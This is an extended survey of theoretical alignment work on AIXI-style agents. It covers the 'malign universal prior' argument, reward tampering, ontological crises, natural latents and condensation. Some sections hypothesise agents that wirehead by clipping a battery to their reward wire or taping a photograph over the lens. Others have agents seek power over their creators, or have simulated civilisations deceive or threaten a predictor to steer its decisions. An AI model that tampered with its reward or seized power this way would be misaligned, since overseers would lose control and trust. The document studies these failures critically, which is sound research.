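The general bound for the rescaled mixture is very weak. For a rule of only 20 bits, $4^{20}$ is about a trillion, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound is possible. Rescaling makes the sum of the squared errors finite, but they also prove that, for some rules, the sum of the errors themselves grows without limit, though very slowly.

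A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to each input. Bauwens and Kuznetsov use the example of sorting films into black-and-white and colour. The rule is simple, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be very complex, so a bound that depends on the complexity of the whole sequence would be nearly useless. Their bound depends only on the classifier, which must run within a fixed time limit.

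The best ordinary result is for a mixture that takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. Its hypotheses don't have to predict the inputs, so the inputs add nothing to their loss. AIXI's own mixture works this way, with actions as inputs and percepts as labels, which is why it avoided joint AIXI's failure. The reflective mixture learns the rule even if the unpredictable part is mixed in with the rest of the percepts.

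### From oracle to algorithm

Nobody can run any of the reflective agents. The search for a reflective oracle converges, but it never indicates which of its answers are final. The number of possibilities also grows very fast. At stage 10, each of ten queries has 1,025 possible answer probabilities, which gives about $10^{30}$ combinations. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical, though they hope its limit-computability will lead to practical methods.

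Stopping the search early would also defeat the oracle's purpose. If two agents each run the search for a fixed time and act on the answers they have, both agents and their predictors are ordinary programs. Putnam's argument then applies again, and one agent could produce a sequence that the other's predictor fails to predict. The two searches may also settle on different answers if they use different lists of queries or stop at different times. Nobody has yet proved how closely two such approximations must agree for the convergence theorems to hold approximately.

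## Whether a rich prior favours worlds run by other agents

AIXI's hypothesis class does not include AIXI itself, but some of its programs simulate worlds that contain computable agents. In 2016, Paul Christiano called the universal prior "malign" because he argued that some of these agents would try to influence anyone who predicts with it, and that they might succeed. The evidence is very different for each of his claims: that such programs exist, that the prior gives them enough weight to matter, and that they would change someone's decisions.

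### How the argument runs

The fullest version is *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), by the alignment researcher Mark Xu. Its starting point is that a very short program can produce a whole world. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. In a suitable language, the rules fit into 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life could evolve, and 2 for a rule that reads the output from one cell at regular intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, though he gives 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. A program's weight in the universal prior doesn't depend on its running time, so it doesn't matter if life takes trillions of steps to appear.

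If the inhabitants work out the laws of their world and notice how short they are, they can infer that their world contributes to the universal prior and that their actions therefore affect its predictions. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move the iron would control the program's output.

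The inhabitants have a motive to do this if someone in another world uses the universal prior to make an important decision. Wyeth calls the predictor's world Predictoria and the manipulators' world Adversaria. The Adversarians simulate Predictoria's history and send the predictor's percepts to the location where their program's output is read. Their program then fits the data perfectly for as long as they like. When the predictor faces a decision they care about, they send something false. For example, if the predictor is choosing which computer program to write and run next, they could try to have themselves written into existence.

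### Whether such programs exist

The class contains programs that print the true history up to some point and then depart from it. Cohen and colleagues relied on this in their theorem about imitation, where the variant program needed extra code to specify when to change its behaviour. Adversaria's program doesn't need this code because the inhabitants decide when to interfere. It contains only the laws, the starting state and the rule for reading the output. Xu uses this to answer the objection that a treacherous program must be longer than an honest one.

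Nobody has proved that a short program leads to inhabitants who want to interfere. Patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so every computable civilisation is contained in some starting pattern, but that pattern might be enormous. The claim that 8 bytes would be enough is a guess. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth says the argument also needs the Adversarians to have a great deal of spare computing power and to care very much about what happens in other possible worlds, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake.

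### Counting the bits

Adversaria's program competes with the plain one, which simulates Predictoria's physics and reads the predictor's percepts from the right place. As long as both fit the history, their relative weight depends only on their lengths. The table below uses Hutter's estimates for the laws of physics and for locating one person. The other numbers are invented.

| What the program must specify | Bits for the original | Bits for the simulated copy |
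|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| The predictor's place among all stars, planets and people | 111 | 0 |
| The place in Adversaria where the output appears | 0 | 50 |
| That the inhabitants choose to interfere (1 chance in 1,000) | 0 | 10 |
| Which predictor they imitate (1 of about 2 billion) | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 16,111 | 16,091 |

Locating the simulated copy takes 20 fewer bits than locating the original, so the copy has $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the weight. But if Adversaria's laws took 40 bits more than Predictoria's, the original's full description would be 20 bits shorter than the copy's, and the original would have about a million times the weight. Forty bits is 0.25% of the length of the laws, and no one can estimate the lengths of these programs anywhere near that precisely.

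The copy could take fewer bits to specify than the plain program, even though a simulation adds a layer and Adversaria also has to pick out the right planet. Wyeth at first rejected the argument because of these additions. He partly changed his mind because the Adversarians would bother to simulate only observers who make decisions. The plain program has to distinguish the predictor from everything else in the universe, and the universal prior does not favour percepts from a robot's camera over percepts from the inside of a star. The extra layer therefore explains why the percepts are those of a decision-maker.

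Xu suggests that the Adversarians can save more bits by ignoring any predictor whose reference machine makes Adversaria hard to describe. He guesses that between one predictor in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that suits them, so concentrating on those saves 20 to 30 bits. He also suggests concentrating on the one decision in a thousand that matters, which saves about 10 more. A predictor could try to prevent the larger saving by choosing its reference machine according to very precise historical data, which would take a lot of computation to simulate.

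Abram Demski pointed out to Wyeth that late moments in Adversaria's history may also take many bits to specify. An arbitrary step among the first $10^{60}$ takes about 200 bits, though some large numbers, such as $10^{60}$ itself, have very short descriptions. The inhabitants also have to guess which cell their world's program reads, because nothing inside Adversaria shows it. Xu expects them to send the same message through many likely channels at once.

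Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about decision theory, thinks the number of copies would settle the matter. In a comment that Wyeth quotes, he supposes that both worlds have the same laws and that Adversaria runs a trillion full-scale copies of Predictoria, each with hidden machines that can alter crucial events. If each copy takes as many bits to locate as the original, the copies together have a trillion times its weight, an advantage of 40 bits. A reply in the discussion of Wyeth's essay denies that a trillion copies have a trillion times the weight of one. Either can be right, depending on how many bits it takes to locate a single copy. The weights of all the places in a world cannot add up to more than the weight of the world. If a 5-bit rule locates one copy, that copy has at least 1/32 of the world's weight, so further copies can raise the total by a factor of at most 32.

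Neither Xu nor Wyeth gives a theorem about the total weight of such programs. Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument but thinks the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

### A problem for more than one prior

Kosoy thinks it's a mistake to blame Solomonoff's prior in particular, because the same thing could happen to any sufficiently capable reasoner that prefers simple explanations and states its hypotheses in terms of its own percepts. In a review of Xu's essay, she illustrates this with a story about a being of godlike intelligence whom wizards summon to save their world. The being finds nothing in that world's laws to suggest a simulation. But it wonders why it is the summoned one and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea, and finds that simulators who wanted to influence its decisions would explain this very well.

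Her remedy, a version of infra-Bayesianism, is to state hypotheses about physics alone, so that no hypothesis has to specify whose percepts it predicts. This would remove the large advantage in description length that simulation hypotheses have, but would keep them in the hypothesis class. She suspects that agents who reason this way in the same universe would come to agree, but when she wrote the review she had not proved this or stated the theorem exactly.

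### Simulators who want different things

Worlds that try to influence the same decision in different directions might cancel each other out, but Xu replies that weight falls so quickly with length that a single world may dominate any given decision. A world 10 bits shorter than its nearest competitor has about a thousand times the weight. Even if 100 worlds were tied, each could interfere on a random 1% of occasions, with a penalty of less than 7 bits, and have full influence on those occasions.

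One commenter on Wyeth's essay objects that you can't infer what the simulators want just from learning that you are in a simulation. Wyeth replies that if there is only one Adversaria, the mixture will predict its values correctly, and if there are several, they may still tend to push in the same direction. But he doubts that they could easily coordinate, because they all live in computable worlds and none of them can calculate the universal prior to find out who its main rivals are.

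### What an uneventful history shows

Suppose Predictoria is real, its percepts contain no noise, and programs like Adversaria's start with a million times the weight of the plain program. Bayes' rule eliminates any program that predicts an interference that does not come. To mislead the mixture, the programs that make a false prediction must hold more than half the total weight, so each success removes more than half of that total. The plain program never loses any weight, so a total that starts at about $2^{20}$ times its weight can halve at most 20 times. The simulators can therefore mislead the predictor at most 20 times. This is another form of the regret bound, and it needs no assumptions about the simulators.

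John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in his review of Xu's essay that in a computable world, a predictor will be free of malign influence if it has seen enough data before anyone relies on it, though no one can calculate how much is enough. Christiano replied that the simulators could behave perfectly until they recognised an important decision on which the predictor would get no feedback, or from which it could not recover. Even if the simulators could deceive the predictor only 20 times, the first deception could do permanent damage.

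Wentworth also noted that the guarantee fails when the world depends on the predictor's own output, and he expected a better treatment of self-reference to remove the whole problem. Christiano thought a predictor with a reflective oracle would have the same problem. Christiano seems to be right, because the bounds for the reflective mixture also limit how often it errs but not how much harm a single error can do.

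Important moments that pass without interference are also evidence against being in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth argues that the moments simulators would choose have short descriptions, and that such moments must become rare. Only about two million descriptions are 20 bits or shorter, so at most one in 480,000 of the first trillion cycles has one. A predictor should eventually learn that it is not in such a simulation.

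Wei Dai had anticipated a reply like this. The simulators could stop each copy soon after interfering with it and use the freed computing power to start a new copy from a version of Predictoria that has not yet seen interference. Untouched copies would then exist at every date, so in his view the combined weight of the simulations would not fall relative to the original, however long Predictoria went without interference.

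This can work for a very long time, but not forever. Each copy is a hypothesis with a fixed prior weight, and copies whose first interference comes at different times are different hypotheses. The weights have a finite sum, so the total weight of copies whose first interference is still to come must shrink to zero, though it may do so extremely slowly. If a time's weight depends on the length of its description, some later time is always simple to describe, and the remaining weight falls more slowly than any computable rate. Wyeth concedes that fear of Adversaria could influence Predictoria for many years, especially around important decisions.

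### Could the simulators work out what to say?

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the Adversarians live inside a program, so they cannot compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who really uses it. At best, they can simulate people who use a computable substitute. But a practical substitute would favour fast programs, because its users would not want to wait for a program to simulate billions of years of irrelevant galaxies. Adversaria's program is short enough to give the Adversarians influence over the universal prior, but it is so slow that they have almost no influence over the priors whose users they can simulate.

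The Adversarians would also have difficulty simulating the predictor. If the predictor runs Adversaria's program, then a simulation of the predictor contains a slower simulation of Adversaria. By the time the Adversarians see the predictor read a particular output, they will have produced that output long ago and can no longer change it. They might guess that the predictor will keep using the same channel, but to decide what to send they would have to forecast the distant future of another world.

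A reply to nostalgebraist says that manipulation takes less knowledge than this. An expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess which signals of competence the government trusts, and exploit them, without building a copy of the government. The reply also defends the idealisation on the grounds that theorists often assume competent agents will find good approximations. Nostalgebraist answers that some idealisations remove what matters. A thin layer of the air flowing past a wing, for example, behaves quite differently from the rest, and a theory that leaves out this layer gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. I think this criticism is fair, because programs with exact access to the prior's predictions would need something like a reflective oracle, and that changes the hypothesis class.

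The predictor has a similar difficulty. The ideal mixture includes Adversaria's predictions automatically because it runs every program, but a real predictor would have to estimate what distant simulators want. If it can't, they can't influence it. David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) argues that a very capable predictor might manage this without using the universal prior. When asked about a pivotal decision, it could reason that simulators would need little compute to run many short simulations containing only the predictor, and would do so to influence predictors like it in real worlds. In this version, the outcome depends on whether the predictor finds such reasoning convincing, not on the bit counts for Adversaria's program.

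Penalising slow programs would weaken Christiano's original argument. Schmidhuber (2002) had already proposed a "speed prior" for a different reason. The universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. A commenter on Wyeth's essay prefers a simpler cutoff that gives equal weight to every program up to a certain length and running time. Such a predictor still makes not many more errors than the best program it considers, and the time limit would usually exclude simulations of whole universes. Another commenter answers that a fast program could itself be a learner with goals, which predicts well almost always and chooses carefully when to be wrong. The error bounds don't rule this out, because they limit only the total error.

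### Whether it would change a decision

Simulators could also control AIXI with a threat, which would work like a dogmatic prior. Suppose most of the weight is on the hypothesis that they will set the agent's reward to 0 forever unless it does what they want. An agent that obeys never learns that the threat was empty, and the limit of 20 deceptions gives no protection, because none of the hypothesis's predictions has failed. A false promise would give them less control, since the agent will notice when the reward doesn't come.

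One commenter on Wyeth's essay proposes that an agent could protect itself by refusing to comply, since simulators gain nothing by threatening an agent that they know will ignore them. The reply is that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any such policy, and a malign hypothesis would be part of that model, where it would look to the agent like an ordinary belief about the consequences of its actions. The proposal also requires the agent to reason about what would happen if its own policy were different, and the commenter admits that nobody has formalised this kind of reasoning.

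Christiano suggests a more promising defence in the discussion of Xu's essay. Malign hypotheses may dominate an agent's predictions about its own experience without dominating what it cares about. Suppose the original world has a millionth of the weight and simulations have the rest, but a decision affects a billion people in the original world and only one observer in a simulation. The expected number of people affected is then about 1,000 in the original and 1 in the simulation, so the agent should act as if it were in the original. This reasoning requires a goal that refers to people in the world. AIXI cannot use it, because its goal is its own reward, which counts just as much in a simulation.

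## Whether goals and concepts can be located in a learned world model

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and all they have in common is that they output percepts, so Hutter defined AIXI's goal as a reward percept. One program may simulate a room atom by atom, another may keep a list of furniture, and a third may contain only a rule for producing pixels. A designer who wants a robot to keep the floor clean cannot find a representation of the floor in all three.

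### A goal that arrives on a wire

Suppose an inspector looks at the floor every evening and, if it is clean, sends the robot a reward along a wire. On one hypothesis clean floors produce the reward, and on another a voltage on the wire does. Both fit the robot's history, but they predict different rewards if the robot clips a battery to the wire. Cleaning earns an average of 0.8 a day, because the inspector is strict, and the battery would earn 1. With 100 days left, a robot that keeps cleaning expects 80. If it tries the battery on the first day, it gets 100 in total if the wire hypothesis is true. Otherwise it gets nothing that day, goes back to cleaning, and expects 79.2. Trying the battery has the higher expected reward whenever the wire hypothesis has a weight above about 4%.

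The robot that expected rewards for broken windows learned its mistake after one evening without the expected reward. When the robot tests the hypothesis that its reward is a voltage, the test confirms it, because the robot does receive the voltage as reward. The robot would stay away from the wire only if it strongly believed that tampering leads into a trap. Once the battery is in place, anyone who might remove it threatens the robot's reward. Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward they chose, citing a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne.

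Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied the problem in 2011 with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before they arrive. They argued that an agent of AIXI's type would use the box to give itself full reward. An agent that wants to reach a particular observation would use it to show itself that observation. An agent that wants to predict its percepts correctly would use it to make them trivial to predict. But an agent that seeks information about its environment has no use for the box, since it learns nothing from percepts it wrote itself.

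In the same year Daniel Dewey proposed a "value learner", an agent that is uncertain about its goal. It gives a probability to each of many utility functions, which are rules that assign a number to every possible history, and treats percepts as evidence about which one is right. A battery on the wire is not evidence that anybody wants a battery there. But the designers have to specify which percepts count as evidence for which utility function, so they still have to say how a person's wishes show up in percepts.

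Wyeth and Hutter have since extended AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function. A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of a history determines the history's utility to any desired precision. Without this condition, an agent may have no best policy. Their example is a button that gives a utility of $1 - 1/t$ if the agent first presses it in cycle *t*. Pressing it one cycle later is always better, but never pressing it gives a utility of zero. The extended agent can have goals other than reward, but its utility still depends only on its actions and percepts, so a robot that wants to see a clean floor can achieve its goal by taping a photograph of one over its lens.

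### Putting the goal inside the model

De Blanc (2011) argues in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that any reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the environment that designers care about. He prefers to define the goal directly in terms of the agent's model of the world.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) argues that a utility function of this kind avoids self-delusion. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from that model's states, as he explained in a 2012 paper. The photograph now gains the robot nothing, because its model contains both the photograph and the dirty floor behind it.

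But the designers write the goal before the agent has learned the model, so they have to describe a floor in a way the agent can match to whatever structures it learns. Hibbard accepted in 2012 that such descriptions are assumptions about the environment, so the method cannot work in every possible environment. His book also gives a reason to expect the matching to get harder. Engineers can specify how a self-driving car should respond to a cyclist because they design most of the car's model themselves. Hibbard expects later systems to learn models that no human mind could follow, such as a model of the relationships among billions of people, and he thinks this will make it difficult to design safeguards into them.

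An agent that improves its model may also discard the parts used to define its goal, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent has to translate its goal into the terms of the new model before it can plan.

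### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. In each step the agent makes a move *x*, the model passes to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. A matrix $T^x$ holds the transition probabilities, and a matrix *A* those of the readings. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states under that distribution. The method also needs a map ψ in the other direction, because it judges the pair by how well each model can simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, make a move there and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same probabilities as if we had made the move in the new model. The translation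 should preserve sensor readings too. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, column by column, and looks for the maps with the smallest total:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi\, T_0^x\, \phi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\, \phi\big) \\
+\;&\sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x\, \psi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\, \psi\big)
\end{aligned}$$

In his example an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a search for the best maps and obtained a φ that sends the new right end to the old one, so the goal survives intact. The same φ also translates goals that he does not discuss:

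| Old cell with utility 1 | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The row for cell 3 shows where the method becomes arbitrary. In the old corridor, cell 3 was both third from the left and next to the right end. In the new corridor, these are different cells, and the designer may have wanted either one. The method gives full utility to cell 4, which is next to the right end, and 0.496 to cell 3, which is third from the left. This affects what the agent does. It would choose reaching cell 3 for certain over a gamble with a 45% chance of cell 4 and otherwise cell 1, because 0.45 is less than 0.496. But the 0.496 comes from matching transition probabilities and doesn't reflect what anyone wanted.

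Symmetry can make the choice of map arbitrary. Suppose a coin lies in one of two sealed boxes, the agent's only move swaps the contents, and the agent never sees inside. Its goal is to have the coin in the left box. Even if the new model is an exact copy of the old one, two maps achieve a perfect score: one that matches left with left, and one that matches left with right and so reverses the goal. De Blanc requires that state labels make no difference, so the method cannot choose between the two maps.

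De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models. He ran the search ten times from random maps and reports the best result, because different runs stopped at different local optima. He suggests that programmers might translate a goal into every candidate model before they switch the agent on, but AIXI has infinitely many candidates, and those whose memory keeps growing have no finite list of states.

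Nate Soares uses the term "ontology identification" for the general task of finding what a goal refers to in a model whose structure nobody knows in advance. His example is an agent that should make diamond, which its programmers define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They write a tool that finds atoms in the agent's first model. The agent then learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no longer has atoms as basic objects. The tool finds no carbon, so every plan scores zero.

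The agent would still act. If it gives the nuclear model a weight of 0.999 and a model with indivisible carbon atoms a weight of 0.001, the second model alone determines which plan it prefers, because the nuclear model assigns the same score to every plan. The agent will therefore pursue whatever would produce the most diamond if carbon atoms were indivisible, even though it is almost certain that they are not.

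### What a silent hypothesis is worth

Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts, and any goal other than a plain sum of rewards must assign these hypotheses a value. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) defend interpreting the end of percepts as the agent's death. A policy chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so an agent that receives no percept never acts again. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

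Wyeth and Hutter calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral when they interpret a hypothesis's missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. This integral generalises the ordinary average to probabilities that do not add up to one. For AIXI's hypotheses, it equals the lowest expected utility over all ways of dividing the missing probability among continuations, so the agent assumes the worst about whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified.

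They illustrate the difference with an environment that offers two actions. The safe action always pays 1. The risky action pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is an even chance that the environment goes silent before paying. Rewards count for 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on, so the safe action is worth 1 in total. If silence is death, an agent that always takes the risk receives its *t*-th reward with probability $2^{-t}$, and its total is

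$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{64} + \cdots\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The agent should therefore choose the safe policy. If silence means ignorance instead, the worst that can follow is the environment's lowest reward, 1, in every later cycle. The total for the risky policy is then 4/3, so the agent should choose it.

The next two rows of the table subtract 1 and then 2 from both rewards.

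| Safe and risky reward | Safe policy, either reading | Risky policy, silence as death | Risky policy, silence as ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −2/3 |

If silence is read as ignorance, the risky policy is always ahead by 1/3, because subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the worst continuation by the same amount as everything else and so cannot change the agent's choice. If silence is read as death, the choice depends on where the designers set zero on the reward scale. The two readings agree whenever 0 is the lowest possible reward. This is the usual convention for AIXI, so the standard theory doesn't require choosing between them.

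The pessimistic calculation also has a technical advantage. If a computer can approximate the utility function and the hypothesis from below, it can approximate the resulting value from below. The death reading generally lacks this property when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and they suggest looking instead for a principled way to rescale the probabilities.

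Neither reading helps much with a goal about the outside world. For example, a robot that guards a dam should care whether the dam holds after the robot is destroyed. Under the death reading, its designers can assign any utility to a history that stops, but the history does not record what happened to the dam afterwards. Under the other reading, the robot assumes the worst, so it would treat every history that stops as one in which the dam fails.

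### When two learners must share a concept

The best case for recovering concepts from a learned model is a theorem by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. A latent is a hidden quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes, as a model of coin flips might use the coin's bias. Wentworth and Lorell consider two Bayesian learners, Alice and Bob, and ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. The theorem involves three conditions:

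- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They may disagree about everything else.
- **Mediation.** Given the value of a learner's latent, the two observables are independent in that learner's model, so the latent explains everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy.** Either observable alone is enough to work out the latent.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. If the learners agree and both their latents satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy.

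The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Given any value of Bob's latent, the two observables are independent. Alice's latent can be computed from either observable, and the two calculations always agree. Two independent quantities can be certain to agree only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's. Conversely, if redundancy fails for one of the observables, Bob can use that observable as his latent. This choice always satisfies mediation, but Alice's latent is not a function of it.

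Suppose a day is either hot or cold with equal probability, and each of two thermometers is right 90% of the time. The weather mediates between the readings, but a single reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Bob could make the same predictions as Alice using a model whose only latent is the first reading, and nobody could reliably recover the weather from that latent. If each thermometer were replaced with a bank of 25, the majority in a bank would be wrong about once in six million days, so the weather would be very nearly a natural latent over the two banks.

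The theorem still holds approximately when there are small errors of this kind. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem implies that any model that uses the coin's bias as its latent determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits. Their other examples include the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which one can estimate from any moderately large region of the gas.

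A universal learner would approximately meet the agreement condition in the long run, because the predictions of any two universal mixtures converge on data from a computable source. For an agent, this result covers only the histories that its own actions produce. A person who wants to share a concept with AIXI must also predict the two observables as well as AIXI does. A person could plausibly do this for the temperature of a room, but not for regularities that only AIXI has detected.

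AIXI can satisfy mediation automatically. A noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones, so for any fixed series of actions we can take the latent to be the deterministic program that prints the percepts. That program fixes both observables, so they are independent given the latent, as mediation requires. AIXI's programs therefore determine every natural latent that a person might use, provided the observables are part of AIXI's percepts.

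This guarantee is limited, because the translation need not identify any part of the program that represents temperature. It can simply run the program and estimate the temperature from the percepts the program prints, as a person would. An engineer with access only to AIXI's predictions could do the same.

Redundancy depends on the concept and the world, so no learner can supply it. Wentworth and Lorell note that a set of observables may have no natural latent, even approximately, and their theorem does not show that "person" or "clean floor" is one. Nor can we use the theorem to tell whether Flip or Count produces an alternating sequence, because once a learner is certain of the whole sequence, any natural latent over two parts of it is a constant.

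### Dividing a model into concepts

A model of the world needs many concepts at once, some more general than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from 2025, concerns when two learners will divide up their models in the same way. Demski (2025), in his review *Condensation*, explains the theory with the analogy of an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook whose tags match the visitor's question. The less text the clerk has to fetch, the better the notebooks are organized.

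Suppose a visitor might ask about fluid mechanics, population dynamics, or both. The answer on fluid mechanics takes 30 pages, and the answer on population dynamics takes 20. Either answer also requires 40 pages on differential equations.

| Arrangement | Fluids only | Populations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined notebook | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Two separate notebooks | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Two notebooks and a shared one on equations | 70 | 60 | 90 |

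Ordinary compression measures only total length, so it does not favour the shared notebook over the combined one. Condensation measures how much one must retrieve to answer every set of questions. It therefore favours a representation that lets one answer typical questions by retrieving a small part of it. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, calls this property local relevance.

In the probabilistic version of the theory, latents take the place of notebooks, and entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, takes the place of length. The score for a set of observations is the sum, over all the latents that contribute to it, of the uncertainty that remains in each once the more general latents are known. The score is never lower than the entropy of the observations, and the condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set.

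Perfect condensation is a strict requirement because any single observation must be enough to determine every latent that contributes to it. Take a coin whose chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4, with equal probability. A single flip has an entropy of 1 bit, but its latents need 1 bit for the bias and 0.81 bits for the flip given the bias. The excess of 0.81 bits is the uncertainty about the bias that remains after one flip. If we treat a batch of 1,000 flips as one observation, the condensation is very close to perfect.

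*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) applies the scores to 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones has a perfect score for the whole set, but it scores badly on the last point alone because all the earlier points contribute to it. A model with latents for the centres of the groups, the centres of the clusters and their common shape does much better on most small sets of points.

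Eisenstat proved that if two learners have perfect condensations of the same observations, their concepts correspond. Each latent in one model, together with all the more general latents above it, is a function of the matching collection in the other model, and vice versa. Another of his theorems bounds how much information is lost in translating between the models when the condensations are imperfect. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is the special case in which a single latent covers all the observations.

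These theorems still apply to few realistic examples. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a looser standard under which a latent need only be recoverable from a large enough set of observations. In its example, the latents are the biases of a collection of dice, and each observation is the sum of two rolls. Eisenstat calls this example somewhat artificial and asks for better ones. In a picture of a tree, a latent for the whole tree and a latent for one branch may be too close in scale for the theory to separate them. For a random walk, two reasonable models can divide time at different points, so each latent in one corresponds to a few latents in the other instead of exactly one.

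AIXI's prior does not encourage condensation, because it weighs programs by total length. As Demski points out, the shortest program for some data may be an incomprehensible mess rather than an elegant scientific theory. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* adds the missing structure explicitly, using a main program that looks up separate strings in a list. Any string the program does not need for part of the output can be deleted without affecting that part. For a picture of two red squares, the list would ideally hold one string for the idea of a red square and one for each particular square.

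The scheme fails on random bits of which 70% are ones. Each bit carries only 0.88 bits of information, but a string in the list cannot be shorter than one bit, so recording the 70% does not shorten the description. A proposed repair lets the main program assign probabilities to the other strings, so that each can take up only a fraction of a bit. Even with a repaired scheme, AIXI would not prefer organised programs, because extra code for the list lowers a program's weight when it leaves the percepts unchanged.

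An engineer might condense AIXI's predictions instead of its programs, since condensation starts from a probability distribution over observations and AIXI supplies one. This would produce a separate, organised model, which might include a latent for whether the floor is clean. That latent's value could serve as the utility function in Wyeth and Hutter's extended AIXI. But if the engineer computes the latent from camera images, the robot can tape a photograph of a clean floor over its lens, and every patch of the image will show a clean floor. To prevent this, the latent would have to depend on what the robot would see if it took the photograph down. The theorems on natural latents and condensation assume a fixed distribution over observations, and do not yet cover an agent whose actions can change which observations it gets.

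## Whether capable learners do build such world models

The attempts to locate a goal in a world model all assume that a capable agent has a world model. AIXI has one by definition. But most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, which means the agent learns how much reward each action tends to bring, or which action to take, without predicting its next percept. If model-free agents can become as capable as AIXI, an engineer who searches such an agent for a representation of the floor may find none.

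### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must encode a model of its world. The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, where the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A goal may consist of many sub-goals to achieve in order, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. The proof also assumes that, for every goal up to some depth, the agent succeeds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Anyone who can set this agent goals and watch its first move can then estimate how the world responds to each action.

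Suppose a robot on an icy floor tries to step onto the next tile and succeeds with a probability *p* that the questioner does not know. The questioner asks it to try the step *N* times, returning to the start after each attempt, and offers two ways to win. If the robot turns left before it begins, it wins if at most *k* attempts succeed. If it turns right, it wins if more than *k* do. The first turn shows which outcome the robot treats as more likely. As the questioner raises *k* from zero, the robot switches from right to left somewhere near $k = Np$, so dividing *k* at the switch by *N* gives an estimate $\hat p$. Its error is at most

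$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{N(1-\delta)}}$$

The better of the two bets wins at least half the time, so the robot's chosen bet must win with probability at least $(1-\delta)/2$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the number of successes differs from *Np* by *d* or more with probability at most $Np(1-p)/d^2$. The robot therefore cannot bet on the wrong side once *k* is further from *Np* than $\sqrt{2Np(1-p)/(1-\delta)}$, and dividing by *N* gives the bound.

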